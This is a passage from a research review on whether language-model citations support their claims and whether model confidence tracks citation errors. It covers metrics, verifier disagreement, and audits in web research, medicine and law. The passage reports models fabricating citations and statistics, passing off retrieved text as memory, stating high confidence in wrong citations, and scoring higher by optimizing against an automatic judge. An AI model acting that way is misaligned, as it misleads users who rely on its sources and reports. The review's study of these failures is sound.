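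Formally, a sentence s in context c is attributable to P if three conditions hold:

1. The meaning of s in c is clear.
2. That meaning can be written as a standalone statement e.
3. A generic hearer would affirm "According to P, e" with "a chosen level of confidence".

The last phrase leaves room for strict and lenient judges.

Rashkin and colleagues asked annotators to rate each output in two stages. Before seeing the source, the annotators said whether they understood the whole output, so that they could not use the source to fill gaps in a vague sentence. They then read the source and said whether it supported everything in the output, so a single unsupported detail made the whole output fail.

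Five trained annotators rated each example. Their agreement on attribution, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was between 0.69 and 0.79 on four datasets. Two of the researchers also rated a small sample and tended to be stricter. For example, they doubted whether a passage about "Adams" was necessarily about the John Adams in the question.

### ALCE's citation recall and precision

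Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, automated this kind of judgment in a benchmark called ALCE. Their judge is an entailment model, which is trained to decide whether one text implies another. Write φ(text, s) = 1 if the model finds that the text implies sentence s, and 0 otherwise. If the sentence cites a set of passages C, then

recall(s) = 1 if C is not empty and φ(all passages in C joined together, s) = 1; otherwise 0.

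A citation c is "irrelevant" if it doesn't support the sentence alone and the other citations support it without c:

φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1.

A citation's precision is 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. An answer's citation recall is the average recall of its sentences, and its citation precision is the average precision of its citations.

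In an invented two-sentence answer, the first sentence, "The Moon is on average 384,400 km from Earth and orbits it in about 27 days," cites passage A for the distance and passage B for the orbit. The second, "The Moon's gravity raises tides," cites passage C, which contains that claim, and passage D, which is about eclipses.

| Citation | Supports the sentence alone? | Do the others suffice without it? | Precision |
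|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | 1 |
| B | No | No | 1 |
| C | Yes | No | 1 |
| D | No | Yes | 0 |

Both sentences have a recall of 1, so the answer's citation recall is 100%. Its citation precision is 75%. But only passage C supports the whole sentence that cites it when read on its own, so the support rate as defined for claim–citation pairs is 25%. A model that gave every citation a confidence of 0.75 would be calibrated against ALCE's precision but overconfident by 50 percentage points against the support rate.

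Splitting the first sentence into two claims, and pairing each with the right passage, would raise the support rate to 75%. But splitting doesn't help when a claim has to be inferred from several sources together. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of the *Lord of the Rings* films, which run for 178, 179 and 201 minutes, or 558 in total. If three web pages each gave the length of one film, no single page would support the total. In such cases, it makes sense to judge the claim against all its sources together, and the model should give one confidence for the whole set.

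When Gao and colleagues compared ALCE with human annotators, it matched their decisions 85% of the time for recall and 78% for precision. It was less reliable when a system had been optimized for its scores. In one test, the system wrote four answers and kept the one with the highest ALCE recall score. On one dataset, this raised the ALCE recall score from 75.3% to 83.9%, but the human score only from 74.7% to 79.3%.

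### Partial support

ALCE's entailment model outputs only yes or no, so it cannot detect when a passage supports only part of a sentence. If such a passage repeats what the other citations cover, ALCE marks it as irrelevant, although a reader might find it useful.

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) used three grades: full, partial and no support. Human judges and GPT-4o graded 6,742 sentences against the first passage each one cited. The humans found full support for 41% of the sentences, and GPT-4o for 46%. Counting partial support as well raises the figures to 65% and 82%. The support rate for the same answers therefore ranges from 41% to 82%, depending on who judges and whether partial support counts.

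Thakur and colleagues gave half a point for partial support. This works for ranking systems against each other but is awkward for calibration, because a confidence of 0.5 could mean either an even chance of full support or certainty of partial support. A cleaner method is to ask the model for the probability of full support, count partial support as a failure, and report the share of partial cases separately.

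Finer grades bring more disagreements, some of which matter little. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese legal reports, has separate labels for "consistent" and "minor omission" but gives them the same score. Agreement between its model judge and a human expert was 0.82 on the labels and 0.87 on the scores. Both figures are Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

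### CiteEval's objection to yes-or-no support

A citation can pass an entailment test and still be a poor choice. *CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an answer that explains inertia and cites a science-fiction film script. The script may support the sentence, but a physics book would be a better source. If the test uses only the cited passage, the script gets a full score even if the system had also retrieved the book. A partly supportive citation can also get too low a score when no better source exists.

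They also object to scoring sentences that don't need a citation, such as those that repeat the user's question, draw a conclusion from earlier sentences or report that nothing was found. Annotators traced 87% of the statements in their dataset to retrieved passages, and the rest to the question, other parts of the answer or the model's own knowledge. A test that requires a source for every sentence counts the other 13% as failures.

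Xu and colleagues had annotators rate citations from 1 to 5, taking into account missing evidence, redundancy and credibility. An automatic AIS recall score had a correlation of 0.41 with these ratings, and their own method, which uses GPT-4o, had a correlation of 0.73. Their method's correlation was higher partly because they built it around the criteria they gave the annotators.

The objection is convincing if the aim is to measure overall citation quality. Measuring calibration still requires a yes-or-no outcome, and "does this source support the claim?" is a clearer question than "is this a good citation?". But researchers should exclude sentences that need no source and not present a high support rate as proof that a system picks good sources.

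### Human and automatic judges

People often agree well when the task is narrow. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), two annotators and a model judge graded 70 items, each a clinical claim paired with a short quotation. Kappa was between 0.81 and 0.86 for every two graders compared. The two legal annotators in *GANDR* reached 0.85 with four labels, but the software's agreement with them was only 0.28. Often the software's label and the annotators' label both meant that a claim lacked full support, but they identified different problems.

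Support is harder to judge for longer passages and broader questions. Thakur and colleagues found that human judges gave the same grade as GPT-4o 56% of the time when they worked from scratch and 72% of the time when they saw its grade first. Seeing the grade may have influenced them, but the two sets of judgments also covered different topics. Another person reassessed 537 pairs and agreed more with GPT-4o (κ = 0.27) than with the original human judges (κ = 0.07). Both values are low, so a single human label is not a reliable standard for this task.

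Entailment models need little compute and give repeatable results, but somebody has to choose a cut-off. Chaganti's model estimates the probability that the source implies the claim, and counts the claim as supported at 0.5 or above. In the runs that used 1,500 characters of each retrieved source, raising the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7 lowered the support rate from 67% to 49%. Chaganti also scored 9,226 claims with a second automatic judge. The two judges gave overall support rates of 51% and 52%, but disagreed on a quarter of the claims.

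*LLMpedia* (2026), which checks encyclopedia articles written by a language model, found that disagreements between a human and a model judge largely cancelled out in the totals. That may be good enough for an overall support rate, but a calibration curve requires the errors to cancel out at every level of confidence.

Language-model judges can follow detailed instructions, so their strictness depends on the prompt and the model. In 85% of the disagreements about full support in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, the model accepted a claim that researchers had rejected. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), by contrast, GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that a human annotator had accepted. The researchers attributed this to the model's strict reading of an instruction to flag overstatement.

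The price of a language-model judge is a poor guide to its quality. Leung and colleagues tested eight judges on 624 claim–citation pairs, many of which they had deliberately corrupted. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of accepted citations that do support their claims with the share of supporting citations that the judge accepts. On factual support, the judges' F1 scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, and the differences were within the margin of error, although the most expensive judge cost about 50 times as much as the cheapest.

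Two judges can have the same F1 score but opposite biases. Suppose 20 of 100 citations are supported. A lenient judge accepts 16 of them and 8 unsupported ones, while a strict judge accepts 12 of them and 1 unsupported one. Both have an F1 of 0.73, but the lenient judge's estimate of the support rate is 24% and the strict judge's is 13%, when the true rate is 20%. Leung and colleagues found such differences in bias between judges with similar scores.

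### Five verifiers on the same answers

Goo and colleagues measured how much the choice of verifier affects the result. Four open models wrote answers to scientific questions in three set-ups, two of them based on published research agents. Five verifiers then judged the citations. The most lenient verifier judged about 3% of them unsupported, and the strictest about 18%.

The verifiers also flagged different citations. On a sample of 300, the published rates imply that AttrScore-3B, a small model trained to judge attribution, flagged 13 and GPT-4o flagged 20, but only 5 were the same. Goo and colleagues measure this with negative-specific agreement:

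2 × (flagged by both) / (flagged by the first + flagged by the second) = 10 / 33 ≈ 0.30.

The value was between 0.27 and 0.30 for the three pairs of verifiers compared in this way. Agreement on which citations were supported was between 0.90 and 0.96, but each verifier accepted most citations, so they would often agree by chance.

Goo and colleagues tested the verifiers on 208 pairs from SciFact, a set of scientific claims and passages with human labels, to find out which verifiers were right. Recall is the share of supported claims that the verifier accepts, and specificity is the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. (ALCE's citation recall is a different measure.) The last column applies the formula in the next part to a system whose true support rate is 0.80.

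| Verifier | Recall | Specificity | Support rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| OpenScholar's judge | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| RAGAS | 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.21 |

AttrScore-3B accepts nearly all supported claims but also almost half of the unsupported ones. DeBERTa-NLI, an entailment model, rarely accepts an unsupported claim but rejects three quarters of the supported ones. The two models differ mostly in strictness. AUROC, which does not depend on a cut-off, was 0.88 for AttrScore-3B, 0.87 for GPT-4o and 0.90 for DeBERTa-NLI, too close to rank the three models. Goo and colleagues chose AttrScore-3B because it was cheap to run, and built a guard around it intended to limit how many unsupported citations are accepted.

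### What a verifier's errors do to a calibration curve

Let r be the true support rate among citations with a given confidence. The verifier correctly accepts a share of the supported citations, equal to its recall, and wrongly accepts a share of the rest, equal to 1 minus its specificity. The support rate it reports is therefore

observed rate = r × recall + (1 − r) × (1 − specificity).

Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated on the citations to which it gives 0.80 confidence. AttrScore-3B would report

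0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.46 ≈ 0.81,

and the model would look calibrated. GPT-4o would report

0.80 × 0.46 + 0.20 × 0.08 ≈ 0.38,

and the same model would look overconfident by 42 points.

AttrScore-3B's good result is partly luck, because its errors cancel out near 0.80. If half of the citations at a confidence of 0.50 were supported, it would mark 68% as supported, and the language model would look underconfident. A perfectly calibrated model's points would fall on a line with a slope of recall + specificity − 1. This slope is 0.44 for AttrScore-3B and 0.38 for GPT-4o, compared with 1 for the diagonal, so the verifiers' errors flatten the reliability diagram as well as shifting it.

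These errors also distort the summary measures. The invented batch of 100 citations in the previous section had an ECE of 0.175 and an AUROC of 0.68. At these error rates, and ignoring chance variation, judging the batch with AttrScore-3B would give an ECE of 0.10 and an AUROC of 0.60. Judging it with GPT-4o would give an ECE of 0.50 and an AUROC of 0.57.

If recall and specificity are known, the formula can be turned around to recover the true rate:

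r = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1).

This assumes that the verifier makes errors at the same rates on the new citations as on the test set. Data from Goo and colleagues show that this assumption can fail badly. GPT-4o labeled 93% of the 300 citations from their research agents as supported. Its recall on SciFact was 0.46, so at the same error rates it would label at most 46% as supported, even if every citation were, and the formula gives an impossible true rate of 224%. DeBERTa-NLI labeled 82% as supported, against a maximum of 25%. AttrScore-3B labeled 96% as supported, only slightly above its maximum of 90%. In a second SciFact test on 802 new pairs, its recall was 0.94 and its specificity was 0.48.

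One likely reason is that the agents wrote their sentences from the passages they cited, which makes support easier to recognize than in SciFact. SciFact's unsupported pairs are also unusual because the passage contradicts the claim instead of leaving it out. The contrast between 0.81 and 0.38 therefore illustrates how errors work, but it is not an estimate for real answers. On the real citations, the most lenient and the strictest of the three differed by 13 points. That is still enough to change a verdict. A model with 0.90 confidence in each of those citations would look underconfident by 6 points under AttrScore-3B and overconfident by 8 under DeBERTa-NLI.

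The calculation also assumes that the verifier's error rates don't vary with the model's confidence. Suppose a model is most confident when its sentence closely follows the wording of the source. The verifier rejects 92% of unsupported claims (a specificity of 0.92) whatever the wording, but it accepts 60% of supported claims when the wording is close and only 30% when it differs. If 80% of the citations in both groups are supported, the verifier will accept about 50% of the citations in the confident group and 26% in the other. The model's confidence would seem to separate good citations from bad ones, when it had only separated citations that are easy to verify from those that are hard. To detect this, a researcher would need human labels for a sample of the system's own citations at each level of confidence.

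## How often do the cited sources support the claims?

Audits of citations measure how often a model's citations pass a given test, but they rarely elicit the model's confidence. Calibrated confidence would match that pass rate. The easiest test is whether the source exists.

### Links that lead nowhere

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested web addresses from two sets of answers. The first set came from ten models and agents answering 100 research questions in Chinese and English, and contained about 23,000 addresses. The second came from three newer models answering expert-written questions in 32 fields, and contained 168,021 addresses.

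A program requested each page and counted the address as "non-resolving" if the server returned an error or did not respond. It did not count the error code that sites use to block automated visitors, because nearly all of those pages are live. The program then searched for each non-resolving address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. If the archive had a copy from any date, the page had once existed and the link had gone stale. If it had none, Rao and colleagues classed the address as hallucinated.

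In the first set, between 5% and 18% of a model's links were dead, and between 3% and 13% had no archived copy. The deep research agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gave 113 links per question, had the highest rate of both. Of the links from OpenAI's agent, 10% were dead but only 3.5% had no archived copy, so most of its dead links led to pages that had once existed. For four GPT models, none of the dead links had an archived copy.

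Rao and colleagues also found that the two deep research agents together hallucinated 10.7% of the addresses they cited, compared with 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary search. But the Gemini agent supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' addresses, and OpenAI's agent did better than six of the eight search models. The agents' higher combined rate therefore reflects the Gemini agent more than deep research in general.

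They call their rates lower bounds, because the program left out some links that were probably dead. But the rates could also be too high for obscure sites, because a real page that the archive never saved counts as hallucinated. Legal audits have a similar problem. According to *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026), the hallucination rates they report depend on how much of the law the reference database covers.

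Dead links are fairly easy to remove. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that ran the same kind of check, so they could correct their citations while answering 435 of the expert questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of addresses, often because of paywalls or blocks on automated visitors. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged, and 7.5% of its final links were not live.

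A model can pass this check by replacing a dead link with any page that loads, so passing does not show that the new page supports the claim.

### Working links to unsupportive pages

For *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) at the consulting firm PwC had 14 models search the web and write cited reports. Software paired each claim with its citations, fetched the cited pages and tested whether the link worked, whether the page was on the same topic as the claim, and whether it backed the claim's facts, numbers and dates. The researchers call the result of the last test "factual accuracy", but it measures whether the page supports the claim, not whether the claim is true.

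For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but the pages supported the claims in only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of cases. For three open models, the support rate was between 24% and 51%. Broken links can explain only a small part of these failures. GPT-5.4's pages were relevant 94% of the time but supported the claim only 48% of the time. At least 46% of its citations therefore led to a relevant page that, in the judge's view, did not support the claim, an error that readers would miss if they only glanced at the headline.

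A system that gave every citation a confidence of 0.90 would be overconfident by 13 percentage points if its citations supported its claims as often as Claude Opus 4.5's do, and by 51 points if they supported them only as often as GPT-5 Mini's.

Some details of the method may have made the rates too low. The language model that judged relevance was given at most 5,000 characters of each page. The paper mentions no limit for the fact check, but if the same limit applied, the judge would have missed any evidence further down and rejected too many claims. The software also applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, so a citation meant for one sentence could fail because it did not support another. Uncertain judgments also counted as failures. Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 decisions by hand to adjust the judge, but do not report how often it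 was wrong.

The sample may also be smaller than the 130 queries the paper describes. Its figures for how often each model produced a cited report include 83.3% and 96.7%, which are impossible with 130 queries but consistent with 30.

In a second experiment, Onweller and colleagues changed the maximum number of tool calls, such as web searches, that two models could make before writing. The table gives the share of claims that passed the fact check.

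| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 30 | 43% | 69% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 70 | 36% | 62% |
| 100 | 37% | 59% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

Relevance stayed above 92% throughout. If GPT-5.4 had given each citation a confidence of 0.79, it would have been calibrated at two calls and overconfident by 62 percentage points at 150. So a confidence score that doesn't depend on how the system did its research can't be calibrated across these settings.

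Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload: the more pages a model reads, the more easily it confuses which fact came from where. This is plausible, but the experiment does not rule out other causes. Longer research may also produce longer reports with more uncited sentences, which the software would attach to the next link. The first and last figures are also uncertain because the paper does not give the number of citations at each depth. GPT-5.4's first figure, 78.6%, could come from as few as 14 citations, 11 of them successes. The 95% interval would then run from about 52% to 92%. The nearly steady fall over seven depths is better evidence of a decline than the size of the drop.

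### The step at which errors enter

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced citation errors through three open-source deep research systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. In each system, a searcher agent extracts or summarizes passages from web pages, a researcher agent combines them into notes with citations, and an orchestrator agent assembles the final report.

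Hirsch and colleagues distinguished several kinds of error by having GPT-5 mini compare each agent's sentences with the material that agent had received. On 50 sentences, the model's labels matched those of human annotators 76% of the time. As an example of the errors, suppose a searcher finds a page that gives the Moon's distance. If the researcher writes down a different figure, that is a hallucination. If it notes the right figure but leaves out the citation, the orchestrator is relying on an uncited note. The orchestrator might also drop a citation the researcher included, or keep only one of two that the sentence needs.

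Agents that handled one document at a time made few mistakes. In AI-Q, 4% of the extracted passages had an error, compared with 62% of the summaries that drew on all the results of a search and 71% of the researcher's notes. Combining documents is evidently harder than handling them one at a time, although AI-Q also ran its researcher on a much weaker model than its orchestrator.

In the final reports, citations supported 59% of the sentences that needed them for AI-Q, 29% for MS-Agent and 7% for TrajectoryKit. Sentences without a citation count as failures, so these figures are lower than the share of cited sentences that were supported. Hirsch and colleagues attribute 85% of the errors in AI-Q's reports to the orchestrator, although it made mistakes in only 31% of its sentences, less than half the researcher's rate. This may be partly because their search for the source of an error starts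 from the final report and stops at the first agent that made an error of its own, so when both agents mishandled a sentence, they attribute the error to the orchestrator.

About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports were hallucinations. In the rest, the orchestrator or researcher had material that supported the sentence, but the citation was missing or incomplete. For TrajectoryKit, which runs on a small open model, 95% of errors were hallucinations. Its orchestrator repeatedly invented a precise statistic and cited a source that did not contain it.

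Giving AI-Q's orchestrator passages from the sources instead of the researcher's notes raised the share of properly cited sentences from about 65% to 70% on 50 queries. On its own, telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information produced about the same increase. The standard errors were 3 to 4 points, so both gains are uncertain.

Agents that run their own experiments make a related mistake. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) checked numbers in papers that AI research agents wrote against the agents' own files instead of cited sources. Of 53 unsupported numbers, 47 appeared in the files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run.

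### Medicine and law

Audits in medicine give very different results depending on how much of the source the judge sees. In *Verifiable by Construction*, 14 models answered 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes using four clinical guidelines, and had to back each claim with a word-for-word quotation. The conditions were favorable because the researchers had generated the questions from the guidelines. When a model quoted the source accurately, the quotation fully supported the claim in 34% to 79% of cases, depending on the model, and at least partly supported it in 83% to 100%.

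Most of the shortfall came from added details. For example, Claude Opus 5 recommended low-dose aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy, but the passage it quoted recommended the aspirin without mentioning the week. Its quotations fully supported only 37% of its claims. When another model searched the guideline sections that Claude Opus 5 had read, it found full support for 85% of the claims, so Claude Opus 5 had often read the evidence but quoted too little of it.

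Some tools used for medical questions still cite sources that may not exist. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* tested models on questions about surgery for a birth defect. Its two reviewers verified all 47 citations from OpenEvidence, a medical search tool. They classed 13 of DeepSeek's 39 citations as fabricated, but they also used that label for articles they could not retrieve.

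In law, the best-known figures combine nonexistent citations with other errors. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a preregistered evaluation in which commercial legal research tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, and reports that general-purpose models did so on at least 58%. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* describes the same 17% to 33% as "fabricated citations", a narrower category than hallucinations. Under either description, the figure is a share of queries, and one answer may cite several cases, so it isn't the rate of unsupported citations. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) separates support from existence by assuming that the legal authority is real and testing whether models can tell if the cited page supports the proposition, which remained difficult.

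Court records show that the problem persists. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations, and the number grew every year. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. Estimating how common the problem is would also require knowing how many filings lawyers and litigants drafted with AI.

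### How often people misquote their sources

People also cite sources that do not support what they write. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that compared about 32,000 statements in medical publications with their cited sources. (In this literature, a "quotation" is any claim attributed to a source, with or without quotation marks.) An estimated 16.9% of the statements were wrong (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%). Results varied so much between studies that a new study could plausibly find an error rate anywhere from 5% to 46%.

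About half of the errors were major (8.0% of all quotations), which usually means that the source does not support the claim at all. In one case, the sources cited for a claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome never mentioned the condition. Minor errors, such as reporting "42 patients" when the source had 42 abscesses in 40 patients, made up 7.8% of quotations.

*Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), an earlier analysis by the same researchers, put the total at 25.4%. The newer figure of 16.9% is lower because it was calculated differently, not because authors have become more careful. Many studies report only how many references they checked, but authors often cite a reference more than once, so the newer analysis estimates the number of quotations and divides by that larger number. Recalculating the 28 older studies in this way gives 17.0%, and the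 newer analysis finds no trend since the 1980s.

The human rate of 83% correct is not directly comparable with the 39% to 77% that Onweller and colleagues found for models. The human figure comes mostly from peer-reviewed journal articles, while the models' reports were first drafts on mixed topics with links to web pages. Human raters, usually two per study, checked the articles, and a model checked the reports. The definitions of an error also differ. Many of the medical studies count it as an error to cite a review article for a result that the review took from another paper. An automatic judge would accept that citation because the review contains the claim.

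The choice of standard can change whether people or models appear to cite more accurately. If only major errors count, people cite correctly about 92% of the time. *Verifiable by Construction* found that 11 of 14 models gave quotations that at least partly supported more than 98% of the claims they accompanied. However, those models were given the right guidelines, while people writing journal articles had to find their own sources. A fair test would have people and models answer the same questions and have the same judges assess both sets of answers.

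### Why the audits disagree

The rates in the table range from 7% to 97%, and much of the spread comes from the way the researchers counted.

| Audit | Unit | Evidence judged | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onweller and colleagues, 11 proprietary models | Claim–citation pair | Fetched web page | 39–77% |
| Hirsch and colleagues | Sentence that needs a citation | Documents the system retrieved | 7–59% |
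| *Verifiable by Construction* | Claim with an exact quotation | The quotation alone | 34–79% |
| Goo and colleagues | Citation in a scientific answer | Full cited passage | 82–97% |
| Baethge and Jergas, human authors | Quotation in a medical publication | Cited source | 83% |

The measured rate of support depends on what is counted, even within one set of reports. On the 50 queries that Hirsch and colleagues used to test their changes, AI-Q scored about 65% when they counted sentences that needed support, but 88% on citation precision, which counts only the citations that the system gave. Systems score lower when whole answers are counted, because one unsupported statement is enough for an answer to fail. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) cites a medical audit by Wu and colleagues in which about 30% of statements from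 GPT-4o with web search were unsupported, while 50% to 90% of the responses from seven models lacked full support. If an answer has five statements and each has an independent 30% chance of being unsupported, there is an 83% chance that at least one is unsupported.

An earlier version of Wu and colleagues' audit, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), also credits a statement if any source in the same response supports it, even if the model attached a different one. This is more generous than scoring each pair of statement and source. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that a substantial share of claims were supported by a page cited elsewhere in the response or by a search result the model never cited. The generous rule would credit the claims supported by a page cited elsewhere, even though their own citations don't support them.

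Differences in the task explain part of the gap between Goo and colleagues' results and those of the other audits. The models that Onweller and colleagues tested had to find sources on the open web, whereas Goo and colleagues gave the models a fixed set of passages, so bad searches could not cause errors. Their range of 82% to 97% comes entirely from the choice of verifier. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey, cites an audit that also found a low error rate on a large sample, with insufficient support for about 11% of 98,020 short claims.

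A company's models can cite sources differently in its consumer products than through its API, so an audit of one is weak evidence about the other. *Sources of Truth* (2026) compared the two on questions about mental health. Through the API, GPT-5.4 mini searched the web for only half of the requests and cited 21 websites in English, while ChatGPT cited 641.

Newer models are not reliably better. On the fact check by Onweller and colleagues, Claude Opus fell from 77% to 54% between versions 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT fell from 59% to 48% between versions 5.2 and 5.4. Claude Sonnet improved from 52% to 59% between versions 4.5 and 4.6. *Commit or Abstain?* also reports no consistent decline in citations to nonexistent sources over eight generations of ChatGPT models.

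Recent models copy text accurately when they have the right documents. Al Kalbani and colleagues gave three tools 102 articles on the Spanish plume, a weather pattern that brings thunderstorms to western Europe, and asked for a supporting quotation from each. All 100 quotations from a coding agent running GPT-5.6 Sol were exact, as were all 101 from one running Claude Opus 5. Google's NotebookLM altered the wording in 7 of 101. But the tools often misjudged how much the articles discussed the plume. They classed 40% to 79% of 84 articles that mention it only in passing as discussing it in substance.

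The same tools then wrote literature reviews, with instructions to call something a consensus only if the articles demonstrated it. NotebookLM still wrote of "absolute consensus", and Al Kalbani and colleagues found that all three tools described the areas of agreement with more confidence than the articles justified.

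## Are models less confident when a citation is wrong?

Models are usually less confident when a citation is wrong, but only slightly. They often state a confidence between 0.8 and 0.95 even when they are wrong. Most of the evidence is about whether an answer is true. In none of the studies below did researchers ask a model how likely a cited page was to support a claim and then read the page, so the evidence about support is indirect.

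### Wrong articles of law

Alrajeh (2026), in *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, tested language models' citations to two data protection laws, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law. The test has 120 questions, each in Arabic and English. Some ask which article governs a subject, such as sending data abroad, some suggest an article that may be wrong and ask for a yes or no, and some ask for an article that does not exist. Three freely available models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron-3-Super-120B) answered from memory and stated their confidence. They could always reply that they were unsure or that no such article existed.

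Limits on free use cut the sample to 372 of the 720 planned responses, with only 55 from Gemini. The questions ran in random order, so the missing responses make the results less precise but should not bias them.

Most answers in this test are citations, so a true answer is the same as a correct citation. Alrajeh calls any citation to the wrong article a "fabrication", whether that article is nonexistent, repealed, or real but about another subject. For example, the models made 12 wrong citations to Article 13 of the Saudi law, a real article about the duty to inform people.

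The models fabricated 90 citations in this sense and gave them a mean confidence of 0.91. They gave 82 of the 90 a confidence of 0.8 or higher, so a reader who rejected every response below 0.8 would have caught only eight.

Across all responses, confidence averaged 0.95 when the response was correct and 0.84 when it was incorrect. This gap of 0.11 overstates how well confidence identifies wrong citations, because confidence in fabricated citations averaged only 0.04 below confidence in correct responses. The incorrect responses also include wrong yes-or-no answers and refusals to name an article that exists, and confidence in these must have averaged about 0.7 to bring the average for incorrect responses down to 0.84.

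About 62% of the responses were correct, but the models' confidence averaged about 0.91, so they were overconfident by about 29 percentage points. Most of this overconfidence came from questions about the Saudi law. The models got about 90% of the GDPR questions right, so they were overconfident by at most about 10 points there. On the Saudi law, they must have been overconfident by nearly 50 points or more.

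When asked which article governed a subject, the models named the right one 94% to 100% of the time for the GDPR and 7% to 40% of the time for the Saudi law. The language of the question made little difference. Many of the errors would be hard for a reader to notice. On answerable questions about the Saudi law, 40% of the wrong citations were within three articles of the right one. When asked which article of the law set a deadline that appears only in separate regulations, such as 72 hours to report a data breach, the models named an article in six of nine responses.

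The difference between the two laws may also explain part of the 0.11 gap. About three quarters of the correct responses were about the GDPR, and 82 of the 90 fabrications were about the Saudi law. A model that was more confident about the GDPR would show a gap between right and wrong responses, even if it was no more confident in right articles than in wrong ones within either law.

### Passages recalled from memory

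In *Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation*, Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) let models cite their own memory. Each model received a question and five retrieved documents. It could cite an extract from a document, or write a passage from memory and cite that with a confidence attached. One question asks for the capital of the country where the Treaty on European Union was signed. A model might quote a document for the place of signing and then recall, with a confidence of 0.8, that the capital of the Netherlands is Amsterdam.

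The researchers measure calibration by the expected calibration error (ECE) of the recalled passages. FActScore splits each passage into short facts and checks them, and a passage with even one false fact counts as incorrect. The ECE therefore measures how closely confidence matches the truth of the passage, but not whether the passage supports the sentence that cites it.

The table gives the ECE for questions that the model could answer either from memory or from the documents.

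| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recite passages from memory, then answer | 0.29 | 0.22 | – |
| Write references as footnotes | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Answer first, then attach sources | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| RAEL, with two examples in the prompt | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| INTRALIGN | 0.10 | 0.10 | – |

The researchers developed the last two methods, RAEL and INTRALIGN. With RAEL, the model reviews the documents and its own knowledge before writing its references and answer. INTRALIGN trains a model to do this using examples that GPT-4o helped to write. To set the target confidence in an example, the researchers have the model write several passages from memory and use the share that contain the right answer. If eight out of ten do, the target is 0.8. The target reflects how often the model recalls the answer, but the test requires every fact in the passage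 to be true.

INTRALIGN did well in most settings, but when the answer was in the documents and not in the model's own knowledge, the 70B model had a higher ECE with INTRALIGN (0.13) than with RAEL alone (0.10). Calibration also varied with the documents. GPT-4o with RAEL had an ECE of 0.10 in the table, but 0.22 when the documents lacked the answer. Across all models, methods and settings, ECE ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. Some of this variation may be noise, since the test set had only about 500 questions, and the results tables omit the number of recalled passages behind each figure. The tables also omit AUROC, so they do not show whether false passages got lower confidence than true ones.

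Shen and colleagues measured support separately, with an entailment model. For GPT-4o with RAEL, in the setting of the table, recalled passages supported 67% of the sentences that cited them, and extracts from documents supported 63%. The models gave no confidence for the extracts, which are the citations that a user could look up.

One experiment shows that expected calibration error (ECE) indicates little about whether citations support the sentences they are attached to. GPT-4o rewrote the documents in the style of Reddit posts, and Llama 3.1 8B answered the questions again. The share of sentences that their citations supported fell from 50% to 29%, while ECE only went from 0.125 to 0.122.

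The models also sometimes presented retrieved text as memory. On questions that a model could not answer from memory, 5% to 15% of its "recalled" passages contained the answer, which it had most likely taken from the retrieved documents. The published averages imply that the models gave these passages a confidence of roughly 0.7 to 0.9.

### Claims checked against Wikipedia

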